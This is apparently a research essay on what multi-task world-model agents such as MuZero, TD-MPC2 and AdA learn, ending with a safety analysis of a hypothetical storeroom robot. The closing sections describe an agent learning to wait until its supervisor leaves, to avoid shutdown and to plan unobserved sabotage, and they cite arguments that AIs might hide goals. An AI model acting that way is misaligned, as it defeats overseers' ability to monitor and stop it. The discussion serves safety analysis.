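TD-MPC2 combines a self-supervised loss with many tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained single models on 80 tasks, made up of all 50 Meta-World tasks and 30 movement tasks such as balancing, walking and swimming. The data came from 240 earlier agents, each trained on one task, and contained 545 million steps of behaviour ranging from random to expert.

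The average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Average score on 80 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 70.6 |

All five models had the same tasks, data and loss, so capacity accounts for the improvement. This result fits the argument that a small network has to leave out information its tasks need. It doesn't show whether the larger models also learned information that no task needed.

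Hansen and colleagues also compared models trained on 15, 30 and 80 tasks. Among models of the same size, those trained on 15 tasks scored highest, which the researchers attribute to having fewer tasks to learn with the same capacity. But the data changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. The 30-task set had about 11.5 million steps per task, while the 80-task set had about 6.8 million, and the extra 50 tasks involved a different robot. The scores are also averages over different sets of tasks, so a lower score doesn't imply that the model knows less about the dynamics.

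TD-MPC2 represents each task by 96 learned numbers and gives them to every part of the network, including the encoder and the latent dynamics function, so its predictions for the same robot can differ between tasks. The learned task representations group together mainly by the robot's body and the objects around it, and less by the goal. This suggests that the model shares knowledge between tasks with similar dynamics, though similar representations don't guarantee identical predictions.

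To test transfer, the researchers trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 tasks and then trained it further on each of 10 new ones. They gave each new task the representation of a similar old one, such as walking for a task that involved running. After 20,000 steps, the model scored about twice as high as an agent that started from scratch, though the benefit varied between tasks. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) also starts from 70-task TD-MPC2 models, but adapts them to 10 new tasks at once while trying to preserve performance on the original 70.

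Faster learning shows that the agent reused something, which could have been the encoder, the dynamics, the policy or the value estimates. Hansen and colleagues didn't test whether TD-MPC2's hidden states contain features that no reward depends on. That test would be more informative than transfer between similar tasks, because it would show directly whether the model had learned more than its tasks required.

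### Training on 200 tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, extended TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks in ten groups, including robot arms, walking robots and Atari games. Their agent, Newt, has the same three kinds of loss. It receives a written instruction for each task, such as pushing a ball to a goal. A fixed list of task numbers would give it no way to represent a new task.

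Newt also learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, recorded from single-task TD-MPC2 agents. It trains on these before it starts acting, and they make up half of the data in every later update. Its knowledge of the dynamics could therefore come from the tasks, the latent-prediction loss, or the demonstrated behaviour.

Hansen and colleagues report that Newt can control a robot for surprisingly long periods without new observations, by following a sequence of actions planned in advance. This is better evidence about the world model than a task score, because errors in the predicted hidden states can accumulate over many steps. But it is evidence only about the parts of the environment that the plans depend on, so a storeroom robot could push the box along its track this way without predicting the lamp.

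In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, an agent that is trained to predict hidden states and rewards but never uses its predictions to plan. On all 200 tasks together, MR.Q learned faster than Newt and reached a similar final score. They then took versions of both agents that had trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps and trained them further on 28 new tasks.

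| Further training on each new task | Newt's average score | MR.Q's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Neither agent could do much on the new tasks at first, even though both had trained on 200 tasks with a prediction loss. That counts against the idea that training this way reliably produces a model ready for any new goal. But the test was harder than Plan2Explore's. Plan2Explore received the new reward function and could train a new policy before acting, whereas these agents had to act on a new task before receiving any reward from it. They may have known the dynamics but misjudged the goal. Newt had also trained for only a tenth as long as in Hansen and colleagues' main experiments.

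Obando-Ceron and colleagues also compared MR.Q with a version that had no encoder or prediction losses and received the robot's state and the instruction directly. This version did worse than MR.Q in three of four groups of tasks and about as well in the fourth, which suggests that prediction losses help when the tasks stay the same. But removing the encoder also changes the architecture, so the losses may not explain the whole difference. The simpler version also matched or beat Newt in all four groups, so good performance on many tasks doesn't require an explicit world model.

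The researchers found that MR.Q's hidden states varied in many more independent ways than the simpler agent's. In one group of 12 tasks, capturing 95% of the variation took 89 dimensions for MR.Q and 21 for the simpler agent. A representation can have few dimensions and still leave nothing out, so this gap doesn't mean that MR.Q knows four times as much. The simpler agent's representation seems to be its raw input, which contains the robot's entire observed state.

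### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Someone who thinks that many tasks lead to a full model can reasonably respond to this evidence by saying that self-supervised losses may work well in multi-task agents because the tasks are diverse.

Part of the reason is the data, because an agent trained with a prediction loss can learn only about transitions in its experience, as the cheetah experiment showed. An agent with tasks for running backward and flipping would have collected the missing examples. The variety in TD-MPC2's 545 million steps likewise came from agents pursuing 80 different rewards, though exploration without rewards can provide similar variety.

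Rewards also influence which features latent prediction applies to. Suppose a storeroom agent has a latent-prediction loss and one task, reaching the charger. Its hidden state can omit the lamp, so latent prediction might never involve it. If the agent gets a second task, being at the door when the lamp is green, the reward loss requires the hidden state to include the lamp. Latent prediction then trains the model on the lamp's behaviour at every step, whereas the second task alone would test that behaviour only through its effect on values. The model needs both latent prediction and the second task, so it makes little sense here to ask which matters more.

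With a reconstruction loss, the hidden state includes a clearly visible lamp from the start, so a reward that depends on the lamp adds much less than it would without reconstruction. The argument that the loss matters more than the number of tasks is therefore strongest for agents with a decoder and weaker for TD-MPC2 and Newt, which don't have one.

The experiments described so far can't show whether the training loss matters more than the number of tasks. The DreamerV3 test changed the learning signals but gave each agent only one task. The TD-MPC2 comparison changed the data along with the number of tasks.

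### An experiment that would separate them

A cleaner experiment would fix the loss and the data and change only the number of rewards. In the storeroom, a robot would first explore without any reward, as Plan2Explore does, and record its experience. The researchers would then calculate many different rewards for the same recorded steps and train one model on a single reward, another on 10, another on 100, and so on.

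They would repeat the whole series with three losses: rewards and values alone, rewards and values with latent prediction, and rewards and values with reconstruction. Every model would have the same size and number of updates. They would hold the total weight of the reward and value losses constant, so that adding rewards didn't also strengthen those losses. They wouldn't give the encoder or the latent dynamics function the task's identity, so that all tasks would share a single model.

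The choice of rewards matters as much as their number. One series could add rewards that depend only on the robot and the door. Another could add rewards that also depend on the box, and then on the lamp. No reward in either series would depend on the supervisor, so testing whether a model can predict the supervisor's behaviour would show whether it had learned something its tasks never required.

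To measure this, the researchers would train a simple decoder to read the lamp and the supervisor from hidden states the encoder computed from real images. They would then apply the decoder, without retraining it, to hidden states the model predicted several steps ahead. If they trained it on the predicted states instead, the decoder itself could learn how the lamp behaves, and the results would overstate what the model had learned. An untrained network would provide a baseline, because even random weights can preserve some of the information in an image.

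| If knowledge depends mainly on | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The number of rewards | Prediction errors fall as rewards increase, even with reward and value losses alone |
| The loss | Errors differ greatly between losses and hardly change as rewards increase |
| Both together | Extra rewards help most when the model also has a latent-prediction loss |

Having many tasks leads an agent to new places, and holding the data fixed in the experiment would hide this effect. A second version could let each agent collect its own data while keeping the loss the same. The difference between the two versions' results would show how much the tasks contribute through experience alone.

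A small version may already be feasible with public data. TD-MPC2's tasks include five for one simulated cheetah, and Hansen and colleagues released their datasets and code. Researchers could pool the cheetah data and probably recalculate all five rewards for every step. Five rewards would be too few to test whether a model gains full knowledge of its environment, and the simulation would also need added features that no reward depends on, such as a lamp in the background.

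## What MuZero agents trained on many tasks have learned

Researchers have trained MuZero-style agents on many tasks and measured some of what the agents learned. The three arguments lead to different predictions about three tests. The first is whether the agent can plan for a reward it has never received. The second is whether the model's hidden states contain a feature that no reward depended on, such as the storeroom's lamp. The third is whether the tasks share one model or use separate parts of the network.

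| Test | If more tasks lead to a full model | If the model stays limited to its tasks | If the loss matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a new reward | Works better as the number of tasks grows | Works only if earlier tasks involved the same parts of the environment | Works after few tasks if the loss was self-supervised |
| Find an unrewarded feature | Possible after enough varied tasks | Not possible, except by accident | Possible with some losses and not others |
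| Share one model | Tasks correct one another's errors | Tasks compete for capacity or separate | No clear prediction |

Planning for a new reward is hard to test. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, point out that agents such as MuZero learn a reward predictor along with their hidden states. When the reward changes, the predictor is wrong even if the dynamics are the same. MuZero's value and policy predictors have the same problem, so an agent with a perfect model of the dynamics could fail at a new task because its predictors were trained on earlier rewards.

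Tamassia and colleagues avoid this by making the model predict a few named properties, such as the robot's coordinates, and calculating the reward from them with a formula that the user can replace. When the user replaces the formula, the agent can plan for the new goal without further training. Their agent extends DreamerV3 and learns from a single task. The multi-task MuZero experiments had no such formula, so their results on new tasks depend on both how well the agent worked out the goal and what it knew about the dynamics.

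### How accurate the model is on one task

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. None of the environments involved randomness, and the agents had no self-supervised loss. To test a model, the researchers chose a state and a sequence of actions, then compared the sum of the discounted rewards the model predicted with the real sum.

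For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short sequences. It grew with the length of the sequence, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the model was trained to predict. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

They also saved copies of each model during training and used them to evaluate the same agent's behaviour at other stages. Each copy was most accurate for the agent's behaviour at the stage when it was saved. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models gave very inaccurate estimates of how good the agent's later, better policies were. A planner can't find a good policy unless its model predicts that the policy will do well.

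The researchers also ran MuZero's tree search without its suggested actions and replaced its value estimates with random continuations inside the model. Search with the learned model then worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than search with the true rules, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When the researchers restored the suggestions, planning did better than following the suggestions alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The suggestions seem to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

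These results are a problem for the argument that training on many rewards rules out every model except the true one. That argument requires accurate values for every action in every state, and these models were inaccurate about unusual actions on the one task they were trained on. More tasks might help, because an agent with 50 tasks behaves in more varied ways, so its training data covers more actions. But the extra accuracy would then come from the data as well as from the rewards.

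### Decoding the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states into images. They used Go on a small board, Gomoku (in which players try to place five stones in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded stones were mostly accurate and stayed clear for the first few predicted steps, but they had blurred by step 20. The Atari images were worse, with small moving objects often blurring or disappearing, especially in predictions further into the future. In all five games, the decoder did worse on situations from early in training, which were unfamiliar to the finished agent.

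In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the hidden state came directly from the current image. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points per game, which would be hard to achieve without tracking the ball. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. A feature's absence from a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it.

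The decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network, so the images don't show what MuZero would have kept without that loss. The loss had no consistent effect on play. The agent with the decoder did somewhat better at Go and Ms. Pac-Man and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong. An earlier paper, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), also found that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful but left its performance about the same. Agents with similar scores can therefore have models of quite different quality, so comparing scores gives only limited evidence about the models.

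### Training on 10 and 45 robot-arm tasks

Anand and colleagues ran the most direct test of reward variety. They trained MuZero on 10 or 45 Meta-World tasks, using 50 million frames of camera images in each case, and then tested it on tasks it hadn't practised. The agent received the last 15 images and its past rewards, which helped it infer which task it was doing. They also trained versions with three self-supervised losses, and a Q-learning agent with a similar network but no planning.

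| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, after 10 million more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 training tasks** | | | |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| With reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| With latent prediction | 82.5% | 17.8% | 51.3% |
| With contrastive prediction | 78.1% | 17.0% | 60.0% |
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| **45 training tasks** | | | |
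| MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| With reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
| With latent prediction | 54.4% | 16.0% | 77.2% |
| With contrastive prediction | 57.5% | 12.5% | 77.3% |
| Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

MuZero was far less successful on new tasks than on those it had practised. Before further training, it still did better on new tasks than Q-learning, so planning or learning a model over several steps probably helped. The reconstruction loss made almost no difference to success on new tasks, and the latent and contrastive prediction losses lowered it. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that the loss matters most. But latent and contrastive prediction also made the agents worse at their training tasks, so their low scores on new tasks may reflect poor training more than missing knowledge. Each figure is the median of only two or three runs.

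MuZero did worse on new tasks after training on 45 tasks than after training on 10, but the two results aren't comparable. The benchmarks have different test tasks, and both agents trained for 50 million frames, which averages 5 million per task with 10 tasks but only 1.1 million with 45. The agent trained on 45 tasks hadn't mastered even its training tasks.

The new tasks also involve more than new rewards. Walker, Vértes and colleagues note in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) that the test tasks of the smaller benchmark include objects and arrangements that the training tasks don't. An agent that has never touched an object has no experience of how it moves, however many rewards it has trained on. The low scores therefore don't show that a model trained on many rewards lacks full knowledge of the environment it trained in.

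In another test, Anand and colleagues kept the objects the same and changed only the goal positions. MuZero succeeded every time at reaching, pushing, and picking up and placing an object. All three arguments are compatible with this result, because the new goals depended on the same features as the old ones. Q-learning also succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, so the test didn't require much of a world model.

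Given 10 million more frames on the new tasks, agents that had trained on other tasks learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Q-learning also benefited, and after training on 45 tasks it finished slightly ahead of MuZero. Q-learning doesn't plan with a model, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, such as a better way of encoding images.

Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons for the weak transfer:

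- The agent's data came from pursuing its training tasks, so they may not cover what other tasks require.
- Training on particular rewards may make the model concentrate too heavily on the features those rewards depend on.
- The agent has to discover the new reward, even if it already knows the dynamics.
- A history of 15 frames may be too short for working out the task.

Of the possible causes, only the model's concentration on particular features supports the argument that training on rewards keeps a model narrow. Poor coverage would also harm a model that learned to predict everything in its data, as happened with the Dreamer agent that learned to run forward and then failed at flips. Even an agent with a full model would do worse if it had difficulty identifying the reward. The experiment can't separate these causes.

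### More game levels and different losses

Anand and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of variety and the loss, because they changed both in their tests on the Procgen video games. They trained agents for 30 million frames on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels. A score of 0 is roughly the worst possible result in a game, and 1 is roughly the best.

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With latent prediction | With contrastive prediction |
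|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The self-supervised losses added at most 0.06 with 10 training levels and between 0.07 and 0.25 with 100 or more. Extra levels also helped MuZero without any of these losses, although its score on the training levels stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. MuZero therefore seems to have learned something from the extra levels that carried over to unfamiliar layouts.

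This is the pattern we would expect if variety and the loss worked together, but the variety here is in environments, not rewards. Most of the results for 10, 100 and unlimited levels also come from a single run. The 500-level results come from three to five runs, across which the reconstruction agent's average score ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The averages also combine very different results from individual games. With 500 levels, contrastive prediction raised the score in Plunder from 0.17 to 0.94 and lowered it in Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.29.

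To see what information the models contained, the researchers attached a decoder to ordinary MuZero without letting it affect the rest of the network. In two games, they compared the decoded images with those from an agent trained with reconstruction. In Chaser, MuZero's hidden states encoded the character's position precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. The model trained with reconstruction could predict the position over several steps.

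Unlike the storeroom's lamp, the details missing from MuZero's predictions were relevant to the task. The positions of characters and enemies affect the score, so a model that predicted everything its task required would have included them. Anand and colleagues conclude that rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the dynamics that matter to the task. If so, the tasks don't reliably determine either the least or the most that the model learns.

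These images need some caution too. *UniZero* (2024) describes earlier evidence that MuZero's predicted hidden states can drift from the ones its encoder produces for the same moment, because no loss keeps them aligned. A decoder trained on encoded states might then fail on predicted states that contain the same information in a different form. Agents with better images also didn't always play better. In Chaser, the reconstruction agent and ordinary MuZero both scored 0.24 on new levels, while the agents trained with latent or contrastive prediction each scored 0.89.

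### Learning before any task

Walker and colleagues tested MuZero agents that explored before they had any task. The agents received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations. The bonus grew with the error of a network trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The agents also had a latent-prediction loss. After exploring, they trained on ordinary task rewards.

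RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a table, is a cleaner test than Meta-World because the objects and dynamics stay the same and only the reward changes. The researchers trained the explorer separately on each of nine tasks and compared it with a MuZero agent trained from scratch. The explorer learned faster, especially on harder tasks such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf. It gained little on easy tasks such as opening a drawer, and its final performance was no better.

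What the agent learned while exploring was therefore useful for rewards it had never received, but the agent trained further before its success was measured. A faster start could come from the dynamics, the image encoder or the habits of movement it had learned.

The researchers investigated these possibilities in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements and a new map in every episode. The agents explored for 150 million steps and then trained on the game's reward for 1 million.

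| Exploration, then training on the reward | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, then MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero, then Q-learning | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning, then MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Q-learning, then Q-learning | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration, MuZero only | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The researchers reset parts of the explorer before training it on the reward. Performance fell when they reset the latent dynamics function, and fell further when they also reset the policy predictor. Keeping the reward and value predictors from exploration made no apparent difference. The agent had therefore learned dynamics that were useful for later rewards, but some of its advantage came from the policy it had learned.

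On Meta-World, where the test tasks had new objects, exploration gave only a small advantage, which lasted for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suspect that knowing how the arm moves wasn't enough. This fits the view that new objects, as well as the changed reward, limited transfer in Anand and colleagues' experiment.

The curiosity bonus in the RoboDesk and Crafter experiments is itself a reward. It can depend on anything in the image, and it changes as the agent gets used to what it sees. In terms of value equivalence, months of curiosity in the storeroom would resemble training on a long series of different rewards, some of which could depend on the lamp. The results therefore may not show that a model can learn broadly without many tasks. Walker and colleagues didn't test exploration without latent prediction, so we can't tell whether the latent prediction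 loss or the changing bonus was responsible for the broad learning.

### One network for many games

Early work on transfer between Atari games was encouraging. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with latent prediction, on data from other games before and during its training on a new game. This improved mean performance by 23% and median by 25%. The games have different rules, so the gain must have come from something more general than shared transition probabilities.

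*UniZero* trained one network to play 26 Atari games. The network keeps a history of recent hidden states and predicts the next hidden state, rewards, values and policies. The paper describes these hidden states as "task-agnostic" and reports that the shared network performed about as well as separate networks.

A small test in the same study shows how latent prediction can also remove information. When MuZero received four consecutive images of Pong, adding the latent-prediction loss helped it learn efficiently. When it was given one image at a time, the version with the loss failed to learn within 500,000 steps. The loss pushed each predicted state towards what a single image contained, and one image of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

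*One Model for All Tasks* found more problems with sharing one network across tasks. When UniZero trained on eight Atari games together, it learned Pong quickly and stayed good at it, but its performance in Seaquest improved at first and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding and its hidden states grew abnormally large. The researchers attribute this to conflicts between games, where a change that improves play in one game worsens it in another.

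Telling the network which game it was playing sped up learning on simple games but didn't prevent the collapse. The most effective change was to replace some of the shared layers with a set of smaller "expert" networks and let a learned router choose a few of them for each input. The researchers trained the resulting agent, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games, on 18 control tasks and on four text adventures, and compared it with UniZero agents that had each trained on one task.

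| Tasks | Measure | Separate UniZero agents | Shared UniZero | Shared ScaleZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | Mean, where 1 is human level | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 26 Atari games | Median | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 18 control tasks | Mean | 787.2 | – | 769.7 |
| 18 control tasks | Median | 875.1 | – | 887.3 |

In the text adventures, ScaleZero matched the separate agents in three games and scored 280 to their 295 in the fourth. The researchers argue that its Atari result shows that knowledge transfers between games. The evidence is weak, because the mean is only 0.01 higher and the median is lower. ScaleZero also has a different architecture from the separate agents, so comparing it with ScaleZero agents trained on one game each would show more clearly whether the other games helped.

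The improvement from separate experts bears more directly on whether tasks share a model. The researchers derive an approximate limit on the conflict between two tasks once the router has settled:

$$\text{conflict} \;\lesssim\; G \cdot \frac{U}{ab}$$

$G$ is the largest conflict within any one expert, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of experts that the two tasks use, and $U$ is the number they share. If each task uses four experts and they share one, the limit is one sixteenth of $G$, and if they share none, it is zero. But tasks that share no experts can't correct each other's errors in those layers, so the design that reduces interference also weakens the case that training on many tasks produces a full model.

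For unrelated games this separation does little harm, since an agent can't learn the rules of Seaquest from Pong. It would matter more if tasks in the same environment used different experts, and ScaleZero's results don't show how often that happens. Its control suite includes several tasks for the same simulated body, such as standing, walking and running, so researchers could check whether those tasks use the same experts. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) also divides its model between tasks, so that one agent can work across dissimilar environments.

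Every version of UniZero and ScaleZero in these comparisons was also trained to predict its next hidden state. Their results therefore can't show what a shared network would learn if it were trained to predict only rewards, values and policies.

### Billions of tasks

AdA, DeepMind's agent for the second version of XLand, comes closer to that condition because its model predicts only rewards, values and policies. Its training algorithm, Muesli, is related to MuZero's. In the main single-player experiment of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and 30 they had designed by hand.

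AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its network's weights don't change between attempts, so it has to keep whatever it learns about a new rule in its memory. With more attempts, its score improved on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-designed ones, it improved about as quickly as human players. In a typical task with hidden rules, it tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then repeated it more efficiently.

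Agents that trained on the 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. This is good evidence that more tasks can produce broader competence, even when agents aren't trained to predict observations. However, the larger pool contained more worlds as well as more games, and the games differed in both their goals and their rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reward variety.

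AdA also failed a task that humans could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its training worlds. We would expect this failure if an agent's knowledge depends on the tasks it trained on, although AdA may have had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it.

AdA's network receives the goal and any visible rules as input, but it can't have a separate model for each of the 25 billion tasks, because it has only 353 million parameters, about one for every 70 tasks. It must have learned something general, but that could be a strategy for experimenting as much as a model of how objects behave. AdA chooses actions directly from its policy network's output, so it can behave well without an accurate model of the next few steps.

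The DeepMind team measured AdA's behaviour, and came closest to examining its model when they tried using prediction errors to choose training tasks. No published study seems to have examined what AdA's model or memory contains. Researchers could give AdA a world with two hidden rules, only one of which matters for its goal. After AdA had seen both rules take effect, they could check whether its memory recorded the irrelevant one.

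### Which predictions were right

The evidence on new rewards weakly suggests that MuZero agents learn a limited model of their environment. MuZero handled new goal positions for familiar objects but did badly on new tasks with unfamiliar objects. No experiment has shown that MuZero plans better for new rewards when it is trained on more rewards in a fixed environment. The best evidence for full knowledge is that AdA improved with a larger task pool, but that improvement depended on varied environments.

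The prediction that the loss matters most held in Procgen, where self-supervised losses improved scores and some of the decoded predictions. It did not hold in Meta-World, at least judging by success on new tasks. The Procgen results also suggest that a better loss achieves little without enough variety in the data, so neither factor is sufficient alone.

Results from training on unrelated games support the prediction that tasks compete within a shared network and are learned better when they are partly separated. It is still unclear whether tasks in the same environment also separate.

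Nobody appears to have tested whether a MuZero agent trained on many rewards retains a feature of its environment that none of those rewards depended on. This test matters most for judging whether the model's knowledge is narrow, because scores can't measure knowledge that the tasks never use. For now, the claim that such a model would omit the storeroom's supervisor rests mainly on theory. The decoded Procgen images show that a model can lack details it needs, but they don't establish that it also lacks unnecessary ones.

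## What a task-limited world model can protect against

Suppose a MuZero-style model really does omit whatever its tasks never depended on. A storeroom robot whose tasks have involved only itself, the door and the box then can't predict when the supervisor will come or go. This could make the robot safer, for the following reasons:

1. An agent can plan something deliberately only if it can predict the results of its actions.
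2. A value-equivalent model predicts only what its training tasks required.
3. The agent therefore can't deliberately plan anything that depends on the rest of its environment.
4. Giving the agent a new objective doesn't remove this limit, because the model still lacks the predictions.

The word "deliberately" limits the safety argument to explicit planning, where a program compares possible courses of action before it acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from implicit planning, where a trained network goes straight to a good action. A chess program that searches through sequences of moves plans explicitly, and a network that proposes a move at once plans implicitly.

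The case for this protection is most convincing for plans that an agent can't practise. Suppose the robot acquires the goal of damaging the charger without the supervisor noticing. It has one chance, because the supervisor will switch it off after a failed attempt. To succeed, it has to predict when the supervisor will leave and for how long. If its world model omits the supervisor, its search can't distinguish damaging the charger while the supervisor is away from damaging it while the supervisor is watching.

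Bengio and colleagues worry about plans of this kind. They argue that an AI less powerful than humans would have reason to hide its goals until it could achieve them, as in a well-planned coup. Trial and error can't teach an AI to succeed on its first attempt, so it would have to predict accurately how the people it was deceiving would behave.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about AI designs that model humans. A system that has learned little about people is less likely to work out how to manipulate them. They note that much safety research relies on human models, because it tries to learn human values from what people say, do and approve of. Overseeing a system also gives it information about its overseers, so avoiding human models may mean giving up some kinds of oversight.

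### A supervisor who can stop the robot

In the original storeroom, the supervisor has no effect, but real supervisors intervene. Suppose this one, when present, switches the robot off as soon as the robot opens the door, which ends the episode with no reward. The robot is at the shut door, three steps from the charger. Opening the door is worth 0.81 if the supervisor is away and 0 if the supervisor is present.

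If the supervisor is there now and leaves with probability 0.2 at each step, the robot can wait and open the door once it is alone. The value $W$ of waiting satisfies

$$W = 0.9\,(0.2 \times 0.81 + 0.8\,W),$$

which gives $W \approx 0.52$. To get this value right, the model has to include the supervisor's presence and the chance of the supervisor leaving. The single task "reach the charger" has taught the robot to act when nobody is watching.

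This is a serious problem for the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues expect many agents to develop a goal of self-preservation, because staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any other goal. For the same reason, shutdown belongs to the task closure of almost any task, if the agent experiences shutdowns in training and they reduce its reward. The people who can switch an agent off are therefore among the things its model is most likely to include, even if the agent has few tasks.

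Rare interventions are an exception, because training can leave very small errors in place. The model might therefore omit an emergency stop that people almost never use. This protection depends on the model being slightly inaccurate, so it could disappear as the agent improves.

Designers could also try to make the robot indifferent to the supervisor by giving it a reward of 0.81 whenever the supervisor switches it off at the door, so that it would gain nothing by waiting. This would remove its motive to avoid the supervisor, but training would still push its model to include the supervisor. MuZero has to predict the reward at each step as well as the value, and this reward arrives only when the supervisor is present. The robot would therefore know enough to avoid the supervisor if its objective changed.

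### Giving the model a new objective

A gap in the model blocks a new objective only if the objective depends on what is missing. Values add up in the same way as rewards, so for any policy $\pi$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$v_\pi^{\,\alpha r_1 + \beta r_2} = \alpha\, v_\pi^{\,r_1} + \beta\, v_\pi^{\,r_2}.$$

A model that gives the right values for two rewards under every policy also gives the right values for any weighted sum of them, including sums with negative weights. A model good enough to plan the best route to the charger is therefore also good enough to plan how to avoid it. Likewise, a narrow chemistry model that could find the least toxic molecule could also find the most toxic one.

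MuZero's models are less accurate about unfamiliar behaviour, so a reversed objective might work badly at first. This weakness would come from limited experience, and a developer who wanted a more accurate model could remove it by collecting more varied data.

The person who sets the objective can also supply the knowledge the model lacks. Suppose the supervisor has gone through the door to inspect the charger, and someone orders the robot to shut the door and keep it shut. The plan involves only the robot and the door, so the robot can carry it out perfectly, trapping a supervisor who isn't in its model.

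An agent can learn a wrong objective that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues describe *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour later. If the charger was always in the same corner during training, the robot might learn to go to that corner and keep doing so after someone moves the charger. A narrow model offers little protection against this, because a goal learned by accident will probably involve features that were useful in training.

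The argument does hold for objectives that depend on omitted features. A robot trained only to reach the charger might have a model in which the box drifts along its track. If someone told it to get the box to the end of the track, it might stand still because it predicts that the box will get there by itself. This gap in the model makes the robot less useful, but it also prevents some misuse, at least until someone trains the robot further.

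### Acting on a wrong model

A planner with a wrong model may fail harmlessly by standing still. It can also do damage, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted value, whether or not the prediction is right.

Searching more can make this worse. Suppose every available plan is really worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best-looking plan appears to be worth about 0.65 when the planner compares 10 plans, 0.75 when it compares 100, and 0.82 when it compares 1,000. Each time, the planner has picked the plan with the largest overestimate. If a plan looks good because the model omits some harm, a thorough search is more likely to find and choose it.

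The storeroom robot could run into the supervisor this way without intending to, and overseers would find this kind of harm hard to catch. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services with limited tasks, and suggests training separate models to predict which actions people would approve of. Drexler notes that such a model can judge a plan's predicted and intended consequences but may miss unpredicted ones. An overseer could in principle tell from the robot's predictions that it planned to hit the supervisor, but if the robot's model omits the supervisor, the collision won't appear in the plan.

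Omitting the supervisor therefore makes deliberate harm less likely and accidental harm more likely. This could be a good trade for a small, slow robot whose collisions do little damage, but it would be a bad one for a heavy vehicle.

### What the other networks may know

Even if MuZero's latent dynamics function omits the supervisor, the agent's other networks can respond to the supervisor in the current image. If the robot loses its reward for opening the door in front of the supervisor, the policy predictor can learn to avoid that action when the supervisor is in view. The value predictor can learn to assign the robot's position a value of 0.52 when the supervisor is there and 0.81 otherwise. The robot would then wait for the supervisor to leave, even if its dynamics function couldn't predict the departure.

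The policy predictor might itself do some planning. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that agents without an explicit world model can learn one implicitly, and that some of them show signs of planning. The MuZero experiments didn't test whether the policy predictor plans.

An agent learns habits from experience that raised or lowered its reward, whereas search can find plans that the agent has never tried. If the policy predictor has learned only habits, a narrow dynamics function still makes new schemes involving the supervisor less likely, but it doesn't prevent the robot from repeating behaviour that worked in training.

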